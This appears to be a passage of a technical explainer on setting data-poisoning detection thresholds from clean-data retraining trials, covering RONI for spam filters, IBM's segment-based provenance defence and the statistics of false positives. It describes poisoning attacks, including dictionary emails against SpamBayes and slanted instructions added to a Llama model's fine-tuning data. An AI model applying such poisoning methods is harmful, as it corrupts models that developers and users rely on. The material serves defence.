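# Setting a data-poisoning detection threshold from performance changes measured on clean data

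## Why clean data needs a threshold at all

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker places altered or crafted examples where the developer will collect them, either to ruin the trained model altogether or to make it fail on a few chosen inputs. NIST, the US standards institute, includes poisoning in its taxonomy of the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning. Systems that retrain regularly on data from outsiders, such as spam filters and sensor networks, are especially exposed.

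One family of defences tests suspect data by training one model with it and another without it, then discarding the data if it makes the model worse. But harmless data also raises or lowers a model's measured performance slightly, and a defender who doesn't know how much change is normal cannot tell poison from ordinary variation. Calibrating a detection threshold means measuring that normal change on clean data and setting the threshold accordingly.

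### A poisoned spam filter

SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked it by sending emails that contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. Whoever labels the training data correctly marks these emails as spam, and the filter then treats every word in them as slightly more suspicious, including the words used in legitimate mail.

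The arithmetic is simple. Let H and S be the numbers of legitimate and spam messages in the training data, and h and s the numbers of each that contain a given word. Before some smoothing, the word's spam score is

H·s / (H·s + S·h)

In a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, a word that occurs in three legitimate messages and one spam has a score of 0.25. Adding 101 dictionary emails, about 1% of the training set, raises the score to 0.97. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the dictionary with 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups, including slang and misspellings, the same 1% caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate messages.

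Poisoned data can also come from a physical instrument. In *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2018) imagine a regulator who trains a model on data from sensors around factories to learn which emissions harm air quality. A factory manager could release a harmful chemical beside the sensors on days when the air is expected to be good, so that the model would fail to link the chemical with bad air. It makes sense to judge all the readings from one sensor together, as one segment, because whoever corrupted one reading probably corrupted the rest.

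### The retraining test

Call whatever is under suspicion the candidate: a single email, say, or a whole segment. The defender trains one model with the candidate and one without it, then runs both on a quiz set, a collection of examples whose correct labels the defender knows. The harm score is the difference:

d = performance without the candidate − performance with it

d is measured in percentage points. If the model gets 92% of the quiz set right without the candidate and 89% with it, d is +3, and the candidate did harm. A negative d means the candidate helped. The sign convention varies in the literature. Blaine Nelson's 2010 dissertation, which develops the spam-filter defence further, subtracts in the opposite order, so harmful emails have negative scores there and the threshold is below the typical clean score.

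To build the two models, some defenders add the candidate to a small base of training data, while others remove it from all the data they have collected. Defenders can also make the comparison without retraining. *RAGuard* (2026), which protects systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, measures a document's influence by leaving it out and generating the answer again. For five documents, this takes six calls to the generator instead of one.

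### Why clean candidates do not score zero

Clean data sometimes has a harm score above zero. This has several causes, and their importance varies between models.

Clean data needs a threshold partly because the quiz set is finite. On a quiz set of 50 messages, each message is worth two points, so a candidate that changes how the filter classifies a single borderline message scores +2 or −2, whatever it does to the filter's quality on mail in general. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, measured how much chance can change test accuracy. He trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and changed only the random seed. Accuracy on the test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best run and the worst.

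To test whether the higher-scoring models were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so almost all the variation came from which images happened to be in the test set. He also found that the models' mistakes on different images were close to independent, which gives a formula for the spread. The formula implies that the noise grows quickly as the test set shrinks. On 100 images of similar difficulty, the same classifier's accuracy would vary by about 1.5 points from run to run, and the difference between two independent runs would vary by about 2. This matters for defenders, who often have no more than a few hundred trusted examples.

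Random seeds matter for any model whose training involves chance. SpamBayes produces the same filter every time from the same messages because it only counts words, whereas a neural network starts from random weights and sees its data in random order. Researchers in training data attribution, who try to measure how much each training example influences a model, have repeatedly run into this problem. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) found that leave-one-out scores, the single-example version of the retraining test, are very sensitive to the seed, the order of the data and the batch size. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), the noise from retraining often outweighs the effect of removing one example.

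Removing a training example can still have an effect when run-to-run variation hides it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment with a small network in which the outputs after retraining looked much the same whichever example was missing, and the differences appeared only in averages over a large number of seeds. Giving both models the same seed may reduce the variation, but is not guaranteed to. Jordan replicated an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights can be enough to produce the full run-to-run variation in predictions, although he found that this depends on how long training lasts. The experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) used both matched seeds and averaging, and needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 examples.

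The rest of the training data is also a sample, so the same candidate may look useful next to one set of examples and redundant next to another. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) estimated how much the choice of labelled examples changes the F1 score, a measure similar to accuracy, of the language model RoBERTa after fine-tuning. The standard deviation was about 0.9 points on a set of film-review sentences and 2.2 points on a task of judging grammar.

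Finally, some clean data lowers performance. A genuine spam message may share much of its vocabulary with the user's work mail, and training on it will make the filter misclassify a few legitimate messages as spam. A defender can average out the noise from the other causes by repeating the test over enough seeds, training samples and quiz sets, but the real differences between clean candidates would remain, and some clean scores would probably still be above zero.

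### From a visible gap to a threshold of zero

The first version of the spam defence had no numerical threshold. Nelson and colleagues called it Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, and dropped an email from training if its impact was "significantly negative". To test an email, they drew a training set of 20 messages and a quiz set of 50, each half spam, trained the filter with and without the email, and counted the change in correct classifications. They averaged the results over five separate draws.

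The test covered 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 repetitions each of seven dictionary-attack variants. Every attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between those two numbers would have caught every attack email with no false alarms.

A quiz set of this kind holds only about 25 legitimate messages, so the drop of 4.4 caused by the most damaging ordinary spam is more than a sixth of them. Much of this drop comes from the tiny training set. Suppose a word occurs in a tenth of legitimate messages and in no spam. In a training set of 20, one spam message containing the word raises its score from 0 to 0.48, but in a training set of 10,000, the same message raises it only to 0.002. Training on 20 messages makes a dictionary attack easy to see,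 but it also magnifies the effect of every ordinary spam message.

The experiment has an obvious weakness as a way of setting thresholds, because Nelson and colleagues could see the gap as a result of having made the attack emails themselves. A defender who has never seen the attack has only the measurements on clean data. Even for a threshold fixed in advance, no false alarms in 120 clean messages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, at the usual 95% confidence. All 120 were also spam, so the experiment did not measure false alarms on legitimate candidate messages. Nelson and colleagues called the results preliminary and reported that RONI could not separate ordinary mail from a focused attack, which aims at one particular future email and may not affect performance on the quiz set. RONI remains a standard reference point, and *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*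 (2025) still lists it among the defences against poisoning.

A group at IBM later tested segments of data instead of single examples. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues grouped untrusted data by its source, such as a device or a user account, and removed one segment at a time. They flagged and deleted a segment if the model was more accurate on a trusted set without it. Any improvement was enough, so the threshold was effectively zero, and they kept a segment if removing it left accuracy unchanged.

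A threshold of zero flags the segments that appear to do harm, which can include many clean ones. Suppose that removing a clean segment makes no difference on average, and that the scores of clean segments are spread symmetrically around zero. A clean segment is then as likely to score above zero as below it, so the rule flags half of the clean segments that don't score exactly zero. The IBM experiments typically had ten honest devices and two compromised ones. Under these assumptions, the defender would discard the data of up to five honest devices, on average, to catch the two compromised ones.

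Clean data usually helps a little, so its scores tend to fall below zero and the rule discards less of it. If clean scores follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of zero flags about 16% of clean segments. That is still a lot when each mistake discards everything one source has contributed. The 2017 procedure also deletes segments as it flags them, so an early mistake shrinks the training data for every later comparison. In some of the IBM tests, the filtered model was less accurate than one trained with no defence.

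### Counting the mistakes

How bad a false alarm is depends on what the rule catches in exchange, and there are three standard measures for this. Take an invented case in which a defender tests 200 segments, 20 of them poisoned, against a threshold of zero:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned segments | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Clean segments | 90 | 90 | 180 |

Recall is the share of poisoned candidates that the rule flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean candidates that it flags, here 90 of 180, or 50%. Precision is the share of flagged candidates that are poisoned, here 18 of 108, or about 17%, so five of every six segments the defender throws away are clean.

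Now suppose the defender raises the threshold until only 9 clean segments exceed it, and 15 of the poisoned ones still do. Recall falls to 75%, but the false-positive rate drops to 5% and precision rises to 63%. Most defenders would accept that trade. But in a real case nobody can fill in the table, so the defender doesn't know where to put the threshold to get this result.

A calibrated threshold addresses this. The defender runs the retraining test on candidates known to be clean, examines the spread of their harm scores, and flags an untrusted candidate only if its score is high compared with theirs. Nelson's dissertation applied this idea to RONI in 2010, so it was already available when the IBM group used a threshold of zero. Baracaldo and colleagues adopted a version of it in their 2018 paper, setting the threshold one standard deviation above the clean mean. Current work applies the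 same principle to other scores. For example, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a defence for models that summarise text, flags a model as poisoned when its score exceeds a "clean-calibrated threshold".

Clean data lets the defender estimate any threshold's false-positive rate before an attack, but not its recall or precision. More clean trials would not help, because recall depends on how much harm the poison does, and precision also depends on how much of the incoming data is poisoned.

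## Running the clean trials

A clean trial measures the harm score once for a candidate known to be clean, and the clean distribution is the spread of scores from many such trials. Nelson published a procedure for running these trials on single emails, and the IBM group later published one for whole segments.

### Calibrating on single emails

Nelson's procedure, from his dissertation, starts with a set of training messages that the defender trusts:

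1. Set aside a random part of the trusted messages as a calibration set.
2. From the rest, draw several pairs of sets. Each pair has a training set and a quiz set with no messages in common, but different pairs may overlap.
3. For each pair, train one filter on the training set and another on the training set plus one calibration message. Run both on the quiz set.
4. Record the change in the number of spam messages the filter catches and, separately, the change in the number of legitimate messages it lets through. Average each change over the pairs.
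5. Do the same for every other calibration message, and then for every message under suspicion.

In the experiments, the trusted inbox held about 1,000 messages. Nelson set aside 25 legitimate messages and 25 spam for calibration, then drew three pairs of training and quiz sets from the remaining 950, with 100 messages in each set. This gave him 50 clean trials, each averaged over the three pairs. He rejected a suspect message if either of its two averages was far enough below the typical calibration result.

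The two counts are separate because a dictionary attack moves them in opposite directions. The attack trains the filter to treat every word as a sign of spam, so it blocks legitimate mail but also catches more spam. When dictionary emails made up 1% of the training data in these inboxes, the share of legitimate mail that the undefended filter classified correctly fell from 97% to 66%, while the share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 98%. On a quiz set that is half spam, overall accuracy would fall by only 6.5 points, even though accuracy on legitimate mail fell by 31. However, using two counts gives every clean message two chances of failing the test, so the false-positive rate can be up to twice that of a single count.

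### Calibrating on whole segments

Baracaldo and colleagues needed clean trials for all the data from one sensor or account. Each of their trials has four steps:

1. Remove one segment at random from the untrusted data.
2. Draw one segment's worth of examples at random from the trusted set.
3. Train one model on the remaining untrusted data, and a second on the same data plus the trusted examples.
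4. Score both models on the trusted examples that step 2 left behind, and store the difference.

They ran 20 such trials in their experiments, and advise running as many as it takes to get a reasonable estimate of the distribution.

The defender first removes one segment from the untrusted data so that the trial uses the same amount of training data as the real test. With twelve devices, the real test compares a model trained on all twelve segments with one trained on eleven. If the defender added a clean segment without first removing one, the trial would compare a model trained on thirteen segments with one trained on twelve.

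Nelson's filters train only on trusted messages, whereas the untrusted base training data here may contain poison. In the IBM experiments with ten honest devices and two compromised ones, removing one device at random always leaves at least one compromised device in the base, and leaves both five times out of six.

If the base contains poison, adding a clean segment dilutes the poison and helps the model more than it otherwise would, so the segment's harm score falls further below zero. This is partly what the defender wants, because the clean segments under test are also tested alongside poison. Their scores fall too, and trials on a perfectly clean base would set the threshold too high for them.

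The rule can flag honest segments if the defender deletes segments as testing proceeds. Suppose a clean segment raises accuracy by 3 points when both compromised devices are in the base and by 1 point when only one is. Ignoring all other noise, five-sixths of the clean trials score −3 and the rest score −1. Their mean is −2.7 and their standard deviation is 0.7, so a threshold one standard deviation above the mean is −1.9. While both compromised devices remain in the base, an honest segment scores −3 and passes. Once the defender deletes one of those devices, honest segments score −1, which is above the threshold, and the rule flags all of them.

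*Detecting And Mitigating Poison Attacks Using Data Provenance* (Baracaldo-Angel, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a patent application for the same method, gives pseudocode that deletes segments as it flags them, like the 2017 procedure. Each deletion changes the training set, so the earlier clean trials may no longer match it. A defender can avoid this mismatch by scoring every segment before deleting any, or by running new clean trials after each deletion. The first option takes less computation. The second helps when many devices are compromised, because removing one of seven poisoned segments may barely improve the model while the other six remain, and a second round gives the defender another chance to catch them.

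Poison in the base can also widen the distribution of clean scores. If the poison has pushed the model's decision boundary into a region with many quiz examples, any small change in the training data will change the model's answers to many of them. This wider spread raises the threshold and lowers recall.

### Matching the trials to the real test

A threshold from clean trials applies to suspect candidates only if the defender measures both the same way. The clean trials should match the real test in candidate size, amount of base training data, quiz size, performance metric and number of averaged repetitions. For neural networks, they should also match in training settings and handling of random seeds.

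Adding 500 clean readings usually changes a model more than adding 50. A smaller base training set magnifies the effect of every candidate, as it did in the first RONI test. Nelson's procedure matches these conditions between clean and suspect trials almost automatically, because it puts calibration messages and suspect messages through the same steps.

The IBM procedure treats clean trials and suspect segments slightly differently. The pseudocode from Baracaldo-Angel and colleagues scores suspect segments on the whole trusted set, but a clean trial uses part of that set as its candidate, leaving only the rest for scoring. One IBM experiment had 300 trusted readings and 100 readings per device, so the pseudocode, taken literally, scores clean trials on 200 readings and suspect segments on 300.

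Suppose that the models trained with and without a clean segment disagree on 4% of the quiz set, and that each disagreement is equally likely to favour either model. On 200 readings there are 8 disagreements, so the difference between the models has a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.8 readings (1.4 percentage points). On 300 readings the standard deviation is about 1.15 points. A threshold set one standard deviation above the clean mean using 200 readings would then be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean for suspects scored on 300, and would flag 11% of clean segments instead of 16%. The defender can fix this by scoring each suspect on a random 200 of the trusted readings.

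A mismatch in the number of repetitions can do much more damage. Suppose that clean segments really do differ in their effect on the model, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points from one segment to another. Testing the same segment again also gives a different result each time, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Independent variances add, and averaging shrinks only the second kind, so the standard deviation of a score averaged over n runs is

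√(0.5² + 1.5²/n)

The standard deviation of the scores is 1.58 points for a single run and 0.69 for an average of ten runs. The table shows the results when the defender sets the threshold one standard deviation above a clean mean of zero. These results assume that scores follow a bell curve and that poisoned segments average 1.5 points of harm, with the same spread as clean ones.

| Runs averaged in clean trials | Runs averaged in real test | Threshold | Clean segments flagged | Poisoned segments flagged |
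|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 16% | 48% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.69 | 16% | 88% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.58 | 1% | 45% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.69 | 33% | 70% |

If a defender calibrates on single runs but averages ten runs for each suspect, the threshold sits 2.3 standard deviations from the clean mean instead of one. Compared with averaging ten runs for both, the false-positive rate falls from 16% to about 1%, and recall falls from 88% to 45%. This mistake is hard to notice because a low false-positive rate looks like success. The opposite mistake is easier to spot because the rule discards a third of the clean segments. When calibration and testing use the same number of runs, averaging ten runs instead of using one raises recall from 48% to 88% without changing the false-positive rate.

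A defender can relax the rule by testing each of several clean segments a few times and estimating the two kinds of variation separately. The spread of repeated results for the same segment gives the 1.5. The spread of the segments' averages, after subtracting the part that comes from retesting, gives the 0.5. The formula then gives the standard deviation for any number of runs, even if the clean trials used a different number.

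A defender has to divide the budget between testing new clean segments and repeating tests on the same ones. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem for machine unlearning methods, which try to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers often evaluate these methods by running them several times on one trained model. Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 image classifiers and ran each method ten times on every one. For most methods, the results varied more between trained models than between runs on the same model, and extra runs on one model can't measure the variation between models. Similarly, a defender who tests one clean segment a hundred times can estimate retraining noise well but can't learn how clean segments differ.

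Translated to clean trials, their formula for the best number of tests per segment is

√( (retest variance / between-segment variance) × (cost of a new segment / cost of one test) )

In the example above, the variance ratio is 2.25/0.25, or 9. If checking a new clean segment by hand takes four times as much effort as running one more test, the best number of tests per segment is √(4 × 9), or six. If new clean segments take no extra effort, one test each is best. The formula minimises the error in an estimated average, so it is only a rough guide for a threshold that also depends on the spread.

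### When there are many segments

In a system with hundreds of sensors, removing one segment may change the model too little to measure. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest that the defender instead pick 10 to 20 segments at random, train one model on them and another on the same segments plus the suspect one, and compare the two models' performance. The defender repeats this several times and compares the average difference with the threshold.

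There is independent evidence that a smaller base helps. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) poisoned a set of CIFAR-10 photographs so that the model would give one test image the wrong label. They then trained models on random subsets and recorded how strongly each model favoured the wrong label. Removing up to half of the training data at random made no difference, which implies that removing any single example from the full set would have had almost no effect. The poison's influence varied only in subsets containing between about 10% and 50% of the data.

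The useful range probably differs between systems. Fifteen segments out of 200 is 7.5% of the data, which would be below the range in that experiment. The defender can't learn from clean trials which base size makes poison most visible, because those trials contain no poisoned candidates. Lin and colleagues dealt with this by averaging each example's effect over subsets of many sizes.

Their method also reuses models. They train a collection of models on random subsets and use a regression to work out how much each example contributed, rather than training a pair of models for every candidate. The method extends to groups of examples from the same user or website, so it could in principle score segments. It needs far fewer models than testing candidates one by one, provided that only a few candidates have a real effect. That assumption is reasonable when few sources are compromised, but poor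 when most are.

The advice to use 10 to 20 segments conflicts with the matching rule if a defender keeps the original clean trials. Those trials use nearly all the untrusted data as the base and store the result of a single comparison, but the modified test uses a small base and averages several comparisons. Both differences affect the spread of the scores. The defender should instead run each clean trial against 10 to 20 random untrusted segments and average the result over as many draws as the modified test uses.

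Drawing new segments for each repetition is also important. If a tenth of all segments are compromised, 15 random ones contain 1.5 compromised segments on average, but about one draw in five contains none. A candidate tested against a single draw may look harmful or helpful because of the other segments in that draw.

### Dividing up the trusted data

Clean candidates and quiz examples come from the same trusted set, so using more for one leaves fewer for the other. This hardly matters when each candidate is a single email. Nelson used 50 of about 1,000 trusted messages for calibration. When the IBM group ran calibrated RONI for comparison, it used 50 calibration examples, 100 quiz examples and a base training set of only 20.

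Segments use up trusted data much faster. In one experiment, Baracaldo and colleagues varied the trusted set from 40 to 400 readings, with 100 readings per device. At the low end of that range, the procedure as written can't work, because a single clean segment would need at least as many readings as the trusted set contains. In another experiment, each device contributed only 10 examples, so taking one segment from a trusted set of 120 left 110 for the quiz.

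The IBM procedure reuses the trusted data by drawing a new random segment for each trial. With 300 trusted readings and 20 trials of 100 readings, each reading is in the clean candidate about seven times and in the quiz set about thirteen times. Because the trials overlap, 20 of them provide less information than 20 independent trials would. A defender with 1,000 trusted readings could instead reserve 500 for the quiz set and split the rest into five separate clean segments. Every candidate would then be tested on the same quiz set, but five segments would give only a rough estimate of how much clean segments differ.

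A random draw from the trusted set also mixes readings from all the trusted sensors, while a real segment comes from a single sensor, which may run slightly warm or be close to a busy road. Mixing averages out these peculiarities, so the clean candidates look more alike than real segments do. The measured spread is then too small, the threshold is too low, and sensors with clean but unusual data fail the test. The IBM experiments could not show this effect if their simulated devices all drew from the same data. When the trusted data comes from several sources, using one source at a time as the clean candidate is safer.

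The size of the quiz set also limits how finely the defender can set the threshold. Accuracy on 200 examples changes in steps of half a percentage point, so thresholds of 0.55 and 0.95 points both flag only candidates that reduce the number of correct answers by at least two. On a very small quiz set, most clean candidates may not change accuracy at all. If all 20 clean trials show zero change, their standard deviation is also zero, and the rule flags any candidate that reduces the number of correct answers by even one.

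Averaging over different quiz sets makes the steps in measured accuracy smaller. The defender can also replace accuracy with a loss, which measures how much probability the model gave to each correct answer. A loss changes slightly even when no classification does. The defender must then use the same loss in the real test.

A defender with no trusted data can't run clean trials. In that case, Baracaldo and colleagues split the untrusted data into a training part and an evaluation part. They test each source only on evaluation data from the other sources, so that a compromised sensor's evaluation data can't make its training data look clean, and they go back to a threshold of zero.

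### Computing cost and retraining noise

Every clean trial requires training two models, so the 20 trials in the IBM experiments took 40 training runs. If the defender deletes nothing until the end, the real test on twelve devices takes 13 runs, one with all the data and one for each device with that device's data left out. Calibration can therefore take about three times as many training runs as the test itself.

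Testing examples one at a time takes even more training runs. With 1,000 suspect messages, 50 calibration messages and three pairs of sets, Nelson's procedure takes 6,300 runs if the defender trains both filters every time. Half of these are unnecessary, because the filter without the candidate is the same for every message tested on a given pair. SpamBayes can also add a message to its existing word counts, which produces the same filter as retraining from scratch. Most models can't be updated this way. Baracaldo and colleagues point out that testing single examples instead of segments multiplies the number of models required by the average segment size, so for devices with 100 readings it takes about 100 times as many.

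Clean trials take longer with neural networks because training has to be repeated. Lanyon and colleagues report that fine-tuning the small language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct took about ten minutes. At that speed, 20 clean trials take almost seven hours, and averaging ten runs in each trial takes nearly three days. The runs are independent, so a defender with ten machines could finish in seven hours, but this quickly becomes impractical for larger models.

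Recent work suggests that a single run is rarely enough. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry, reports twelve fine-tuning runs on training sets of different sizes, all tested on the same 1,000 items. Every run got the same 92.0% of the items right and the same 1.8% wrong, while results on the other 62 items varied between runs. Adding 348 training examples with the seed fixed changed the score by only ten items. A defender who saw a ten-item difference in one comparison could not tell whether it came from the data or the randomness of training.

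The noise can be larger when a model learns from scratch on little data. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) reports results for ResNet-50, an image classifier, trained repeatedly on the same small set of object images. Accuracy averaged about 57%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, over both 8 runs and 80 runs. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove all of this variation, because graphics processors can carry out parallel operations in a different order on each run.

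These figures allow a rough estimate of how many repetitions a defender needs. Suppose the defender wants to detect a given amount of harm and therefore wants the standard error of the averaged score to be half that amount. The number of with-and-without comparisons is then

(standard deviation of one comparison / standard error)²

For Jordan's CIFAR-10 classifier on a quiz set of 100 images, one comparison has a standard deviation of about 2 points. Detecting 1 point of harm with a standard error of 0.5 points takes (2/0.5)², or 16 comparisons, which is 32 training runs. For the ResNet-50 models, each model has a standard deviation of 3 points, so the difference between two has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, and detecting the same harm takes 72 comparisons. These figures apply when the two models in a comparison train independently, without matched seeds.

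Single training examples are much harder to test because their effects are small. If one example lowers accuracy by 0.02 points on the full CIFAR-10 test set, where one comparison has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, the defender needs 400 comparisons to detect it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* attributes this difficulty to low signal relative to noise, not to a fault in the leave-one-out test. Testing a whole segment helps because the harm from many poisoned examples adds up, while the noise from random seeds stays roughly the same. If a segment costs the model several points, a few repetitions may be enough.

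Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, give a similar estimate for influence measurements in general. They treat influence as the statistical question of how easily one can tell models trained with some data from models trained without it. They write that answering this by brute force means retraining hundreds of times with the data and hundreds of times without it.

An average can hide how much an example's effect varies between training runs. Suppose that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and does nothing in the rest. Both removals have the same average effect, but a defender who runs ten comparisons has about a one-in-three chance of never seeing the second example do harm. The result of every run is therefore worth keeping as well as the average.

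To avoid the retraining, Panda and colleagues estimate influence from the gradients, the adjustments a model makes at each step, recorded during a single training run. They tested this method by adding 50 instructions slanted against Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B. The top fifth of the training data, ranked by influence, contained more than 60% of the slanted instructions, compared with 44% for an earlier gradient method. However, they measured influence on test questions about Biden, so they already knew where the attack would show. A defender who doesn't know the target would have to use a general quiz set and might miss the attack, as RONI missed focused attacks.

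## Placing the threshold at the mean plus k standard deviations

After the clean trials, the defender has to turn the list of harm scores into a threshold. A simple rule uses the mean of the list, m, its standard deviation, s, and a multiplier k that the defender chooses. It flags a candidate if

d > m + k·s

Both of the main published procedures use a version of this rule. Baracaldo and colleagues set k to 1. Nelson set it to 3 and measured from the median of the clean scores instead of the mean. He applied this threshold separately to his counts for spam and for legitimate mail.

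The two multipliers suit different workloads. Nelson tested 1,000 messages at a time, while the IBM group had only twelve devices to test. With k = 1, Nelson could have expected to lose at least 150 clean messages. He could also set a high threshold and still catch dictionary emails, because they scored more than five standard deviations from the clean median.

### A worked example

Suppose a defender runs 20 clean trials on a quiz set of 200 examples, where accuracy changes in steps of half a point. These are the (invented) harm scores in order:

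−2.5, −1.5, −1.5, −1.5, −1.0, −1.0, −1.0, −1.0, −1.0, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0

The 20 scores add up to −10, so their mean m is −0.5, which means that a clean segment raises accuracy by half a point on average. To get the standard deviation s, the defender subtracts the mean from each score, squares the results and adds them up, which gives 19. Dividing by one less than the number of trials and taking the square root gives s = √(19/19) = 1. The threshold m + ks is therefore 0.5 for k = 1, 1.5 for k = 2 and 2.5 for k = 3.

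With k = 1, the rule would flag two of the defender's own 20 clean segments, the ones that scored 1.0 and 2.0. A third clean segment scored exactly 0.5, which equals the threshold, so the rule would flag it only if it also flagged ties. Ties are common when scores move in coarse steps, so the defender should decide how to treat them before testing any suspect segments.

The threshold can also be below zero. If clean segments raise accuracy by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1, then k = 1 puts the threshold at −2, and the rule discards a segment that raises accuracy by only 1 point. This may be the right decision, because a segment that mixes honest readings with poison could still help the model, but less than honest data would. A defender who cares only about accuracy could instead use the higher of zero and m + k·s.

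### False-positive rates when the clean distribution is known

With unlimited clean trials, the defender would know the true mean μ and standard deviation σ of the clean distribution. The false-positive rate would then depend only on k and the shape of the distribution.

The scores of clean candidates are usually assumed to follow a normal distribution. Subtracting μ from a score and dividing by σ then gives a standard normal variable, and the rule flags the candidate if this variable is greater than k. The probability of flagging a clean candidate is 15.9% for k = 1, 2.3% for k = 2 and 0.13% for k = 3.

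The bell curve is a reasonable first guess when harm scores consist mostly of many small, random disagreements between two models. But real clean data need not follow it, and Cantelli's inequality gives the worst case for any shape. To derive it, let x be a clean score minus μ, so that x averages zero, and let c be any positive number. Whenever x is at least kσ, the square (x + c)² is at least (kσ + c)². The average of (x + c)² over all clean candidates is σ² + c². The share of clean candidates with x at or above kσ therefore can't be larger than

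(σ² + c²) / (kσ + c)²

This limit holds for every positive c. It is lowest when c = σ/k, where it simplifies to

1 / (1 + k²)

So the false-positive rate is at most 50% for k = 1, 20% for k = 2 and 10% for k = 3.

The distributions that reach these limits are unusual but plausible. For k = 3, nine-tenths of clean segments would score a third of a standard deviation below the mean, and the other tenth would score three standard deviations above it. Something close to this could happen if one in ten sensors supplying clean data stood beside a busy road and its readings worsened the model's performance.

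If the clean distribution has a single peak, a related inequality lowers the limits to 33%, 8.9% and 4.4%. Even then, a threshold at three standard deviations could flag about 33 times as many clean candidates as it would under a normal distribution.

### What changes with only 20 trials

In practice, m and s are estimates. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faces the same problem in groundwater monitoring, where it needs to know whether a new measurement from a well is higher than the normal background explains. EPA's *Unified Guidance* (2009) sets a limit for one new measurement from n background measurements:

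m + t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

The square root is there because a new clean score and the estimated mean both vary. The score has variance σ² and the mean of n scores has variance σ²/n, so the difference between them has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). The factor t comes from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution because s is also uncertain.

The false-positive rate for a given k is the probability that a new clean score exceeds m + k·s. With 20 trials, this equals the probability that a t variable with 19 degrees of freedom exceeds k/√(1 + 1/20). The table compares these rates with the rates for a known mean and standard deviation.

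| k | Normal, mean and SD known | Normal, mean and SD estimated from 20 trials | Single peak, mean and SD known | Any shape, mean and SD known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 17% | at most 33% | at most 50% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.3% | at most 8.9% | at most 20% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.4% | at most 4.4% | at most 10% |

Estimating the mean and standard deviation from 20 trials barely changes the false-positive rate for k = 1 but triples it for k = 3. The limits in the last two columns no longer hold when the defender has to estimate these values. If one clean segment in a hundred seriously harms the model, 20 independent trials will include none of these segments 82% of the time, and s will then be too small.

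The rates for 20 trials are also averages over all the calibrations a defender might have run, but a defender calibrates once and uses that threshold for every suspect. If the scores are normally distributed, 19s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with 19 degrees of freedom. It falls between 8.9 and 32.9 in 95% of calibrations, so the 95% confidence interval for σ runs from 0.76s to 1.46s.

The estimated standard deviation s will usually be between 0.69 and 1.31 times the true value σ. At the low end, a threshold of three estimated standard deviations is only about 2.1σ above the mean, which raises the false-positive rate from 0.13% to 2%. At the high end, the threshold is 3.9σ above the mean, so the rule flags almost no clean data but misses more poison.

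Clean trials can, by chance, give a threshold that is too low. To guard against this, a defender can set k to a tolerance factor, which is large enough that, with a chosen level of confidence, the threshold is above a chosen share of all clean scores. For 20 trials, the EPA gives a factor of 2.396 for 95% of scores with 95% confidence. If clean scores are normally distributed, 95% of defenders who run 20 trials and set their threshold at m + 2.396s will have a false-positive rate of 5% or less.

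The factor comes from a condition on m and s. The threshold is above 95% of clean scores when m + k·s is at least μ + 1.645σ. Rearranging this gives

(√n·(μ − m)/σ + 1.645·√n) / (s/σ) ≤ k·√n

The left-hand side follows a noncentral t distribution, a shifted version of the t distribution that statistical software can compute. The tolerance factor is the 95th percentile of this noncentral distribution divided by √n.

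For a 5% false-positive rate, k is 1.64 if the mean and standard deviation are known. If they are estimated from 20 trials, k is 1.77 for a rate that averages 5% over many calibrations, or 2.40 for 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%. For a 1% rate, the corresponding values are 2.33, 2.60 and 3.30.

More trials reduce the extra margin. The factor for 95% of scores is 2.911 with 10 trials, 2.065 with 50 and 1.927 with 100. With 100 trials instead of 20, the defender can lower the threshold by almost half a standard deviation at the same confidence, which will catch some more poison. *Constructing Statistical Intervals Assuming a Normal Distribution Using Simple Tabulations* lists factors of both kinds, including some for limits that must hold for several new values at once.

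### How many honest devices the rule removes

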